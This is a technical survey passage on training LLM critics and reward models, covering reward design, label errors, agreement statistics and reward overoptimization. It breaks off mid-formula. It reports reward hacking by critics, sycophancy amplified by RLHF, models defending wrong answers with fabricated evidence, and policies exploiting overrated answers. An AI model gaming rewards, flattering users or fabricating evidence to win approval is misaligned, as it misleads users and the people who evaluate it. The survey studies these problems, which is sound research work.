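Critics that reason before giving a verdict mostly have simpler rewards, and their gold labels often come from other models. *JudgeLRM*, for example, trains a critic to score two answers from 1 to 10, using 100,000 examples scored by GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4 gave the two answers 8 and 5. The critic earns 2 for picking the right winner, 1 more for matching both scores (or 0.6 for being off by at most two points in total), and 0.2 if the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's. An output of 8 and 5 earns 3.2, 9 and 5 earns 2.8, and 8 and 6 earns 2.6. An output of 5 and 8 loses 1.5. Correct formatting earns another point in each case. The 0.2 is called a confidence reward, but a critic that exaggerates the gap still gets it, so it gives no incentive to be well calibrated.

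The 7-billion-parameter version of JudgeLRM agreed with human labels on 78.3% of the PandaLM test set, compared with 64.0% for its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4, which labelled the critic's training data, agreed with them on 66.5% in earlier work. The critic may therefore match people better than GPT-4 does, though the prompts probably differed. The improvement may not extend to other tests. On RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs, *RM-R1* lists JudgeLRM at 75.2%, while Huang and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B without critic training at 77.4%. Those figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

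Huang and colleagues trained their critic, Think-J, on two collections of human preferences, HelpSteer2-Preference and HH-RLHF. They first fine-tuned the model on 707 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the human label and a penalty for bad formatting. An optional reward term compared the critic's stated strength of preference, from 1 to 3, with the labelled strength. They kept that scale short because models in training tended to push their scores to the extremes. The strength term raised the 32-billion-parameter critic's accuracy on RewardBench from 89.5% to 90.5% but lowered the 7-billion-parameter critic's from 85.3% to 84.5%. Raising the term's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the larger critic's accuracy to 74.8%.

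*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest reward of the three, +1 when the critic picked the preferred response and −1 when it picked the other. The researchers put more work into how the critic reasons. It first decides whether the request is a chat or a reasoning task. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and applies it. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself before picking the better response. The preference pairs came from public collections covering chat, code and mathematics, and o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 9,000 reasoning traces for an initial round of fine-tuning.

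On RewardBench, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B model scored 85.8%. RL alone raised the score to 89.5%. Adding instructions to write rubrics then raised it to 90.1%, sorting the requests raised it to 90.8%, and adding the traces before RL raised it to 91.4%. RL alone accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement on this benchmark. When Chen and colleagues ran RL without the traces on a smaller model, its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. They suspect overfitting caused the drop.

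### Is it the RL that helps?

All three groups also trained a supervised model on the same preference data, which allows a more direct comparison.

| Critic | Test | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JudgeLRM*, 7B | PandaLM, human labels (F1) | 68.0 | 75.1 |
| *JudgeLRM*, 7B | JudgeLM, GPT-4 labels (F1) | 83.1 | 84.7 |
| Think-J, Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench (%) | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Average of three benchmarks (%) | 77.4 | 81.2 |

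RL beat supervised training every time, but these comparisons usually change two things at once. The supervised models for Think-J and RM-R1 gave a verdict without reasoning, while the RL critics reasoned first. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues also report that a model trained only on the 9,000 reasoning traces, without RL, reached 79.2%, compared with 77.4% for supervised training on the full set of verdicts. So roughly half of RL's 3.8-point advantage came from imitating stronger models' reasoning, and the rest came from RL on the full data.

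The Think-J experiments are better evidence for RL itself. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on correct verdicts and their reasoning gave 79.8%, less than training on verdicts alone, while RL gave 85.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to learning from wrong judgments as well as right ones. But the benefit over older methods depends on the base model. With Llama 3 8B, the RL critic scored 84.1% and a Bradley–Terry classifier trained on the same pairs scored 83.9%, so a developer who only needs rankings would lose almost nothing by using the classifier.

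In JudgeLRM, RL improved agreement with human labels much more than agreement with GPT-4's labels. The supervised model imitated GPT-4 almost as well as the RL critic did, but less of what it learned carried over to human judgments.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, argue that researchers have concentrated on new algorithms and neglected data. They collected 2.5 million examples of choosing between two answers, rating a single answer, checking answers with and without a reference, and finding the faulty step in a solution. The labels came from people, strong models and answer keys, and a program inserted errors into some examples. To train their critics, called FARE, they sampled four judgments per example and fine-tuned on one picked at random from those with the correct verdict. They then repeated the process on new examples with the updated model.

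The table compares FARE with two families of critics trained with RL, Whitehouse and colleagues' J1 and Chen and colleagues' RM-R1. JudgeBench here requires a correct verdict in both response orders, while PPE Correctness uses a single order.

| Model | JudgeBench (%) | PPE Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J1-8B | 42.0 | 59.2 |
| RM-R1-14B | 46.9 | 64.0 |
| FARE-8B | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| FARE-8B's starting model | 48.3 | 60.5 |
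| J1-70B | 60.0 | 72.8 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 74.4 |
| FARE-20B's starting model (gpt-oss-20B) | 59.4 | 71.7 |

FARE matches or beats larger critics trained with RL, but much of its lead comes from newer base models. Before any critic training, gpt-oss-20B was already within 1.1 points of J1-70B on both JudgeBench and PPE Correctness. FARE's training added 4.9 and 2.7 points, respectively. Supervised training can therefore produce a very good critic, but showing that it beats RL would require training the same base model on the same data with each method.

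FARE's method is also closer to RL than "supervised" suggests, because the critic learns from its own outputs and a program keeps those whose verdicts match the gold label. The main difference from GRPO is that FARE discards wrong verdicts instead of making them less likely. In the earlier sorting task, FARE would randomly keep either verdict 1 or verdict 4, so half the time the critic would train on choosing whichever response came first.

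### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reward for the verdict alone can also reinforce subtler mistakes in reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives an example in which a critic compares two responses about the causes of the French Revolution. The critic calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Since the verdicts match, the critic earns the full reward despite its false statement that both responses are correct.

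The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare critics' reasons with the written explanations of human annotators in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. Critiques were flawed for 44.2% of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 critic, 33.6% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom produces the right number. A critic choosing between two responses, however, can guess and be right half the time. If it finds the real difference in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it gets 70% of verdicts right, and 43% of those correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

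The measured rates of flawed critiques are probably somewhat too high. A critique counts as flawed if it differs too much from the annotator's, even if it gives another good reason. The researchers checked the comparison method on only 49 hand-labelled critiques, where its best versions were right about 92–94% of the time.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models that match human verdicts generally match human reasons too, but that o3-mini matched human reasons almost 50% less than another model with similar accuracy on verdicts. The paper calls this a failure to detect "deceptive alignment", but that is too strong, since a model can give poor reasons without trying to deceive.

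Even critiques that researchers present as good examples can contain doubtful reasons. Chen and colleagues show an RM-R1 critic comparing two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The critic gives accuracy the most weight and marks one list down for including vision loss, on the grounds that this is not typical. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, so the objection is weak at best. A reward of +1 for the right verdict would not discourage it.

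One remedy is to reward the critic's reasons as well as its verdict. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a wrong verdict earns 0, a correct verdict earns 1, and a correct verdict whose main arguments sufficiently match the annotator's earns a bonus. On the 49 examples, GPT-5-mini judged critiques correctly 49% of the time when asked directly whether they were right, and 86% of the time when it compared their main arguments with those in the human critique. The comparison also has to penalize irrelevant points. Rewarding only the share of human points that the critic mentioned led to reward hacking, presumably because the critic could list every possible complaint.

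From about 70 steps into training, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained with this bonus chose the better response more often than the same models trained on verdicts alone. Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict the bonus on pairs that have only a preference label. They kept updating this predictor during training because it becomes less accurate as the critic's writing changes.

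### Learning from the annotator's explanation

In a method from September 2026, Hong and colleagues use the written explanations without turning them into a reward. One model plays two roles. As the student, it sees the request and the two responses and writes a judgment. As the teacher, it sees the same text plus the annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation, and it calculates how likely each possible next word is at every point in the student's judgment. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the critic gets a separate signal for every word, including those that name its criteria. In a sample of judgments, the passages that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the words (strictly, tokens) but accounted for 44.4% of the difference between student and teacher.

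The explanation makes the teacher more certain at some positions and less certain at others. After reading that one response "correctly includes" something, the teacher gave the criterion "correctness" a probability of 0.97, where the student had been undecided. While judging a story, the student gave "originality" a probability of 0.83, but the annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "correctness" and "fidelity". Hong and colleagues suspected that copying the confident choices teaches the critic to memorize particular words, so they trained only on the 30% of positions where the explanation reduced the teacher's certainty most (or increased it least).

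They compared this with a variant of GRPO that rewards only the verdict, using the same human-labelled pairs. The table shows accuracy on the RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 benchmarks for critics built from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Test | RL on verdicts | Explanations, all positions | Explanations, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
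| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

Explanations helped most where a judge has to decide what matters. RL on verdicts did as well or better in mathematics, where everyone agrees that the answer should be correct, and better on one of the safety tests. Without position selection, the gains and losses cancelled out. Ignoring 70% of positions worked better than ignoring 30% or 50%, which gave averages of only 80.6 and 80.7. A 4-billion-parameter critic also did best at 70%, averaging 79.0 against 76.1 for RL, which makes it less likely that the larger critic's result was luck.

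The critics trained on explanations had information that the RL critic lacked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the explanations are useful, but it doesn't show that this method uses them better than an RL reward for matching reasons would. Hong and colleagues also note that the method can't help much if an annotator's explanation is generic or leaves out the deciding criterion.

### Predicting how people's ratings spread

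A written explanation records why one annotator preferred a response, but it doesn't show how many others would disagree. Some researchers have trained critics to predict this disagreement. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of having a critic give one rating when people's ratings vary. It trains language models so that their probabilities for each rating match the shares of annotators who gave it. Earlier "distributional" reward models also output a range of values, but they inferred it from preferences and needed changes to the model's architecture. Training on the annotators' actual ratings requires neither that inference nor those changes.

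*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) reads the probabilities that the critic gives to each rating immediately after the prompt, and rescales them to add up to 1. It then adjusts the critic's internal activations at one layer, without changing its weights, to move these probabilities closer to the human ones. For the answer in the seven-person example, the target would be 43% for a score of 1, 29% each for 4 and 5, and 0% for 2 and 3. A developer could still calculate the most common score, the median or the mean from this output, and also see that people disagreed about the answer.

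Like TrustJudge, this method suits critics that give a rating without reasoning first. A critic that does reason first, like Think-J or RM-R1, would instead have to write out its estimated percentages and be rewarded for them under a proper scoring rule. The rewards for JudgeLRM, Think-J and RM-R1 don't use such percentages, since each evaluates a single verdict or pair of scores.

The target distribution is an estimate, because, as *Human-Residual Steering* notes, shares from a limited number of annotators may differ from those in the wider population. If 43% of a large population would give the answer a 1, the share in a random group of seven would typically be off by about 19 percentage points, and halving that error would take 28 people. A critic can still learn accurate probabilities from small groups, or even from one rating per answer, because errors in individual labels partly average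 out over many similar answers. Checking its predicted distribution for one particular answer takes many more people.

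## When is agreement with gold labels the same as being right?

A critic can match human labels more often than a flawless critic would. Higher agreement means higher accuracy only if the critic and the labelers tend to make mistakes on different items.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Take a question with two possible answers, such as which of two responses is better. Let *a* be the probability that the critic is right and *g* the probability that the gold label is right. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

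ag + (1 − a)(1 − g) = (1 − g) + (2g − 1)a

Agreement rises with the critic's accuracy *a* whenever the labels' accuracy *g* is above 0.5. With labels that are right 90% of the time, critics with accuracies of 80%, 90% and 100% agree with them 74%, 82% and 90% of the time. Agreement understates the best critics' accuracy but ranks the three correctly.

Now suppose the errors aren't independent, and let *d* be the probability that the critic and the label are both wrong on the same item. At least one of them is right with probability 1 − d, so both are right with probability a + g − 1 + d. Adding the cases where both are wrong gives

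agreement = a + g − 1 + 2d

A flawless critic has *a* = 1 and *d* = 0, so it agrees with the labels with probability *g*. Another critic agrees with them more often if *d* is greater than (1 − *a*)/2, meaning that more than half of its errors are also errors in the labels. The table assumes that 90% of the labels are correct.

| Critic | Accuracy | Share of its errors also in the labels | Agreement |
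|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100% | none to share | 90% |
| Independent errors | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Half its errors shared | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Reproduces every label | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The last three critics are equally accurate, but their agreement with the gold labels ranges from 82% to 100%. Conversely, a critic that agrees with these labels 90% of the time could be anywhere from 80% to 100% accurate.

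### Which errors a critic can learn

Random label errors slow training without changing its direction. In the sorting example, the four verdicts had advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, and a wrong gold label would have reversed all four signs. So if labels are right with probability *g*, the average update is 2*g* − 1 times the update under perfect labels, which is 80% of it when *g* is 0.9 and 20% when *g* is 0.6. A critic that sees the same pairs many times could memorize wrong labels, but this wouldn't help it match labels on new pairs.

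When label errors follow a pattern, a critic can earn more reward by copying them. Suppose annotators label 1,000 pairs. In 100 of them, the worse response sounds much more confident, and the annotators choose it 80 times. They make only 20 mistakes on the other 900 pairs, so their labels are 90% accurate overall. A critic that can tell the two kinds of pair apart earns the most reward by choosing the confident response in the 100 pairs and the better response in the rest. It agrees with 960 of the 1,000 labels but is right on only 900 pairs, while a flawless critic agrees with only 900 labels. So an average *g* above 0.5 is not enough. Labels have to be right more often than not within every group of items that the critic can tell apart.

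If the annotators had chosen the confident response in only 40 of the 100 pairs, the correct verdict would still earn the most reward. When only the verdict is rewarded, a weak bias does little harm until it changes the majority label. After that, the critic is wrong more often than the annotators, because a critic trained on labels that are wrong 55% of the time learns to be wrong every time. A Bradley–Terry reward model, by contrast, learns even biases that leave the majority right, because its scores reflect how often people prefer each kind of answer.

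### Errors that follow a pattern

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured one such bias in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer in a cautious or an assertive tone, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the answers and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

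| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so chance could explain some of the differences between tones in their column, and they knew what they were looking for. But chance can't explain why the crowdworkers missed about nine in ten of the errors in assertive answers.

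Ordinary quality control would not have caught this. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, the crowdworkers passed more than 97% of attention checks, and their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues count as good. In the same experiment, factual errors had only a small effect on overall quality scores, while refusing to answer had the largest. In the experiment on tone, assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This doesn't show that people reward assertiveness, since better answers may simply sound more assertive. Either way, a critic trained on those scores could use tone as a shortcut.

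Later work found a similar problem with flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews studies in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference, and others in which people favoured longer answers. It also describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with fabricated or selective evidence, and human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

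In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace this flattery back to the labels. They define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief, and they show mathematically how a bias towards agreement in people's comparisons makes the learned reward higher for agreeing with the user than for correcting them. Optimizing a policy against that reward then makes sycophancy more common. They argue that optimization can amplify the bias, but that the bias has to come from the reward. The reward was higher for agreeing in a nontrivial fraction of the prompts they tested.

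Wrong labels can also lower the score of a critic that is right. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported claims in news summaries from SummEval and QAGS-C, two datasets with expert labels. On about 9% of summaries, the two models agreed with each other but not with the label. Two people then reviewed conflicts between the models and the labels. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models 87% of the time on SummEval and 71% on QAGS-C.

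The reviewers overturned 100 labels in all, including 72 where the original annotators had missed an unsupported claim. On QAGS-C, where the reviewers checked every conflict, the corrections raised GPT-5 Mini's measured accuracy from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%, widening the gap between the two critics from 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points.

These figures probably overstate how often the models were right. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, neither had experience in detecting such errors, and they saw each model's reasons and the passage it had flagged before deciding. A majority vote of five labels, two of which came from the models, settled any disagreement the reviewers couldn't resolve. Still, a reviewer can check a flagged passage against the article, which limits how much a persuasive explanation could mislead them.

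Some patterns in gold labels may come from the conditions in which raters work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing labels for changes in a rater's state during annotation. If such changes affect many raters in the same way, hiring more raters under the same conditions would not average out the effect.

### Two panels, one set of summaries

In the cases so far, people missed something they could have checked. Two panels can also disagree consistently without either making an obvious mistake, as Narayanan found using SummEval's separate expert and crowdworker ratings. The dataset contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

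Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B rate the same summaries and correlated its scores with each panel's average. For comparison, the table also shows how well the experts' average predicts the crowd's, and how well one crowdworker predicts the average of the other four.

| Quality | Critic and experts | Critic and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
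| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would consider this critic useful after testing it against the experts' ratings but would discard it after testing it against the crowd's. Noise in the crowd's ratings doesn't explain the difference. The crowd's average had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts' average, so a critic that captured what the crowdworkers had in common could have reached a correlation of about 0.9 with the crowd's average.

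A weak critic doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowd either. Narayanan tested six Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip at 3 billion, but correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts predicted the crowd's judgments no better than the largest critic did.

Narayanan then found that the system that wrote a summary explained 18–34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The article being summarized explained 11–16% of the variance in the crowd's ratings, against about 6% expected by chance. A critic trained on the crowd's ratings could therefore improve its agreement with them by learning which articles get high ratings, but this would not help it choose between two summaries of the same article.

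Even so, the article accounts for only a small part of what the crowdworkers agree on. Most of their agreement is specific to individual summaries yet almost unrelated to the experts' ratings, and the study doesn't identify what it reflects. Length explains almost none of it. A tendency to rate all four qualities from one overall impression doesn't explain it either, because the crowd's overall scores correlated at only 0.07 with the experts'.

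The checks don't rule out the possibility that the dataset pairs crowd ratings with the wrong summaries of the same article. Such a mix-up would remove any link between the ratings and the system but leave the crowdworkers' agreement with each other intact. Narayanan verified the data partly by reproducing published agreement statistics, but these would be the same after such a mix-up. SummEval also reports almost no correlation between the panels, so any mix-up would have to date from the original data. Nothing in the study shows that one occurred.

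If the data are sound, the result doesn't show that the crowdworkers did poor work, and Narayanan warns against reading it that way. They had passed a screening and earned about $12 an hour on average. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, which raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.41 to 0.71, while the crowdworkers rated once and separately. The experts' ratings are more useful for comparing summarization systems because they distinguish between the systems. But the reviewers in Atasoy and colleagues' study overturned many labels derived from these experts' ratings, so the expert panel is not error-free.

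### When more than one rating is defensible

A gold label can also mislead when nobody has made a mistake. A careful rater who is asked whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may think that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which the rater must pick one option. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

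Suppose ten people are asked whether the comment is toxic. Three think only "yes" is reasonable, three think only "no" is, and four would accept either. If those four pick "no" when forced to choose, the result is three votes for "yes" and seven for "no", even though seven of the ten would accept "yes". The votes would be the same if all seven "no" voters had firmly rejected "yes".

Ambiguous comments affect which critic looks best. Suppose people find both "yes" and "no" reasonable when asked whether some comments are toxic, and the gold label for each is "no". One critic detects exactly the same ambiguity as people do but picks "yes" for those comments, so it disagrees with the gold label on all of them. A second critic detects no ambiguity and always answers "no", so it agrees perfectly. If the purpose is to catch comments that most people could reasonably call toxic, the second critic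 misses all of them despite its higher agreement.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that critics chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than critics chosen using response sets, though the typical gap would be smaller.

An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* shows that which critic is best can depend on something the labels don't record. Its dataset of online comments combines "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the raters who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic". The critics had to flag comments that at least half of all raters would accept as toxic. If the assumed share was 20%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five critics, matching the human decision on 68% of comments. If it was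 30%, Mistral Small was best at 84%, and Sonnet fell to 55%. Sonnet ranked first on ordinary agreement with the majority label in both cases.

The earlier version also includes simulations in which careless rating errors affected the choice of critic less than forced choice did. A careless error lowers every critic's agreement, while forced choice can favour one critic over another. But the simulated critics did not share the raters' errors. A critic trained with an agreement reward may learn many of those errors from the labels, so the simulations don't show that careless errors matter less for such critics.

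### The case for agreement

For some kinds of quality, accuracy can only mean agreement with people. If a magazine wants a critic to pick the headlines its readers will find funniest, the critic has to predict the readers' reactions. A critic that picked other headlines and called them "really" funnier would be wrong. Here *g* equals 1 by definition, so there is no gap between agreement and accuracy.

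A defender of agreement can go further and argue that there is no fact about the right label beyond a panel's considered verdict. Every correction to a human label in this section came from other humans. Hosking and colleagues checked the crowdworkers, and two reviewers checked the experts. Calling the second group's verdict "the truth" may only mean trusting one panel more than another. On this view, a developer should choose a panel whose judgment matters for the task, give it time and good instructions, and treat its considered verdict as the target.

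This argument is persuasive about humour, tone and much of what makes writing good, but it is weaker where a rating depends on something people can check. A crowdworker who marks an assertive answer as free of factual errors, then sees that it gives the wrong date for a battle, would presumably withdraw the rating. The rating was wrong by the crowdworker's own standard, so we don't need a better panel to show that it was wrong. The word "considered" therefore matters in the defence, because training data usually records people's first verdicts, which can differ from the ones they would reach after checking.

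Many ratings mix the two kinds of judgment. For example, a medical answer's helpfulness depends partly on whether the dose is right and partly on whether the explanation is clear to the reader. Agreement with a suitable panel is a reasonable target for clarity, but the dose needs checking against a reference.

Even for matters of taste, "agreement with humans" is an incomplete target unless it specifies which humans. If SummEval's data are sound, its experts and crowdworkers each have stable views about which summaries are relevant, but the two groups' views are almost unrelated. A developer might reasonably choose the experts because their ratings distinguish between systems, or the crowdworkers because they better represent ordinary readers. A higher agreement score with one group doesn't show that it was the right group to choose.

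### Estimating how often raters are wrong

Several people's ratings of the same items can provide some evidence of how accurate each person is, even without an answer key. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates how often each rater confuses one category with another, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

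A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose each rater answers yes-or-no questions, is equally likely to err whether the correct answer is yes or no, and errs independently of the others. Let *c* be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1. Two raters then agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2, so doubling their agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their *c* values.

If Ana and Ben agree on 82% of items, and each agrees with Cara on 74%, the products are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. Ana's *c* squared is 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.64, so her *c* is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. Ben's accuracy is also 90%, and Cara's is 80%. A program can therefore estimate all three accuracies without being given any correct answers, provided the raters do better than chance.

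The independence assumption is the weak point. Suppose one answer to each question looks right, and the three people pick it 90%, 90% and 80% of the time. If that answer is wrong on a tenth of the questions, their real accuracies are 82%, 82% and 74%. Their agreement rates don't change, so the method's estimates are still 90%, 90% and 80%. It measures how closely each rater follows the judgment the raters share, including any shared preference for confident prose. Applied to all eight SummEval raters at once, it would probably rate the five crowdworkers as more accurate than the other three, because they are the larger group whose members agree with one another.

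Replacing people with language models doesn't avoid the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) argues that correlated errors undermine panels of models. By a standard formula, nine votes with a correlation of 0.44 between every pair carry only as much information as two independent votes.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the labels are wrong, the formula for agreement can run backwards. With independent errors, the critic's accuracy is

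a = (agreement − (1 − g)) / (2g − 1)

If the labels are 90% accurate and a critic agrees with 82% of them, the formula gives the critic an accuracy of (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. For the critic that reproduces every label, it gives 0.9/0.8 = 112.5%, which is impossible and so at least shows that the assumption failed. The critic that shares half its errors with the labels is more worrying, because the formula gives a plausible 100% when the critic's true accuracy is 90%.

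*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general correction, which accounts for people accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones at different rates. Epidemiologists have used the same idea since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose human checkers accept 95% of a policy's right answers, 20% of its wrong ones, and 65% of its answers overall. The policy's accuracy is then (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 60%.

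To correct a critic's measured accuracy in this way, a developer needs human error rates that were measured on a trusted set of items and also hold for the other items. The critic's errors must also be independent of the human errors among items with the same true label. Rewarding agreement undermines this independence, because the critic is rewarded for repeating the annotators' mistakes. The correction is therefore least trustworthy for critics trained on labels from the same kind of panel. If the human error rates are unknown, one noisy label per item generally isn't enough to determine accuracy, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues point out.

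They also apply the correction to critics, using multiple-choice questions with an answer key. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the critic, judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but a critic that accepted every answer would have scored 80.5%. Estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy through this critic would take about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of answers directly, because the critic's own error rates have to be measured first. Only six of the 56 pairings of critic and answering model would have saved any human labels.

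The training reward can also include a correction for label errors, but one based on a single overall error rate achieves little. It multiplies the reward gap between matching and missing a label by the same constant on every item, and GRPO cancels that constant when it divides by the standard deviation. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the correction would improve training only if the developer knew that 80% of labels were wrong on the 100 pairs where the worse response is confident. For those pairs 2g − 1 is −0.6, so the correction would reverse the reward. In Yue and Vance's study of toxic comments, the standard correction, which assumes that errors are evenly spread, made the estimate of the trend worse.

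### Asking for every reasonable rating

Response sets help when an item has more than one defensible answer, but they don't correct raters' mistakes. A developer can ask people to mark every defensible option and give the critic credit for any verdict that enough of them would accept. In many tasks it is simpler to add a "maybe" option and tell people to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no careless errors, forced choices reveal their response sets only if the task has an option for each possible set. In their simulations, one rating per item on a task with such options was as useful for choosing a critic as three ratings per item on a task without them.

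The method assumes that raters can tell a reasonable alternative from one they haven't thought about carefully. If they accept almost every rating, almost any critic will pass. A rater who misses a factual error will also leave the correct rating out of the set of acceptable ratings, just as confidently as under forced choice.

### Sending disagreements to experts

In adjudication, more careful or better-qualified people settle disputed labels. This relies on them seeing what the first raters missed and not being swayed by the critic's explanation. The choice of items to review matters as much as the choice of reviewers. Reviewing only the items on which the critic and the label disagree is a common way to save money, but it misses the errors a critic has learned from its labels, because the two agree on those items.

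The critic trained on the 1,000 pairs disagreed with 40 labels. The label was wrong on 20 of these pairs, and the critic was wrong on the other 20. If experts reviewed all 40 and made no mistakes, the critic's measured accuracy would rise from 96% to 98%, although its true accuracy is 90%. Experts who review only the disagreements would never see the 80 errors that the critic shares with the annotators, so this kind of review can raise a critic's measured accuracy but can't lower it.

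*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a better design. Human adjudicators, who did not see the benchmark labels, worked from a set of 990 items and reviewed every one that JEV or GPT-6, the two critics, had got wrong according to those labels. They also reviewed a control sample of items that both critics had got right. The paper concludes that the difference between the two critics reflects their quality and that the benchmark labels, if anything, understate it. Not every low score can therefore be blamed on label errors. For the critic trained on the 1,000 pairs, a random check of 100 items on which it agreed with the label would find about eight where both were wrong, provided the adjudicators weren't misled by the same confident tone.

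## Does agreement predict how well a critic trains another model?

Agreement with gold labels only loosely predicts how well a critic will train a policy. A test measures agreement on a fixed set of outputs, but training keeps changing the policy's outputs to raise their ratings, and may shift them towards ones the critic overrates. The critic also has to give different scores to the policy's answers, and agreement statistics don't measure whether it does.

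### How a policy finds a critic's mistakes

Suppose a critic rates a policy's answers out of 10. Of the policy's ordinary answers, 89% deserve a 5 and 10% deserve a 9, and the critic scores all of these correctly. The other 1% deserve a 2, but something about them leads the critic to give them a 10, so it is right about 99% of ordinary answers. The table shows the average result when a developer samples several answers to a request and keeps the one the critic rates highest.

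| Answers sampled | Critic's score for the chosen answer | Score it deserves | Critic is right about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 99% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 82% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 37% |
| 300 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 5% |

Selecting the top-rated answer helps when there are few samples, because that answer's rating of 9 is usually correct. With more samples, at least one answer is nearly always overrated, and it gets selected. RL can have the same effect. With eight answers per group, about 8% of groups would contain an overrated answer at the start of training. That answer would get the highest reward in its group, so each update would make the policy produce more answers like it, and more groups would contain one.

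Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and used its preferences to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. When they picked the best of many samples, the change in gold score closely followed

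d(α − βd)

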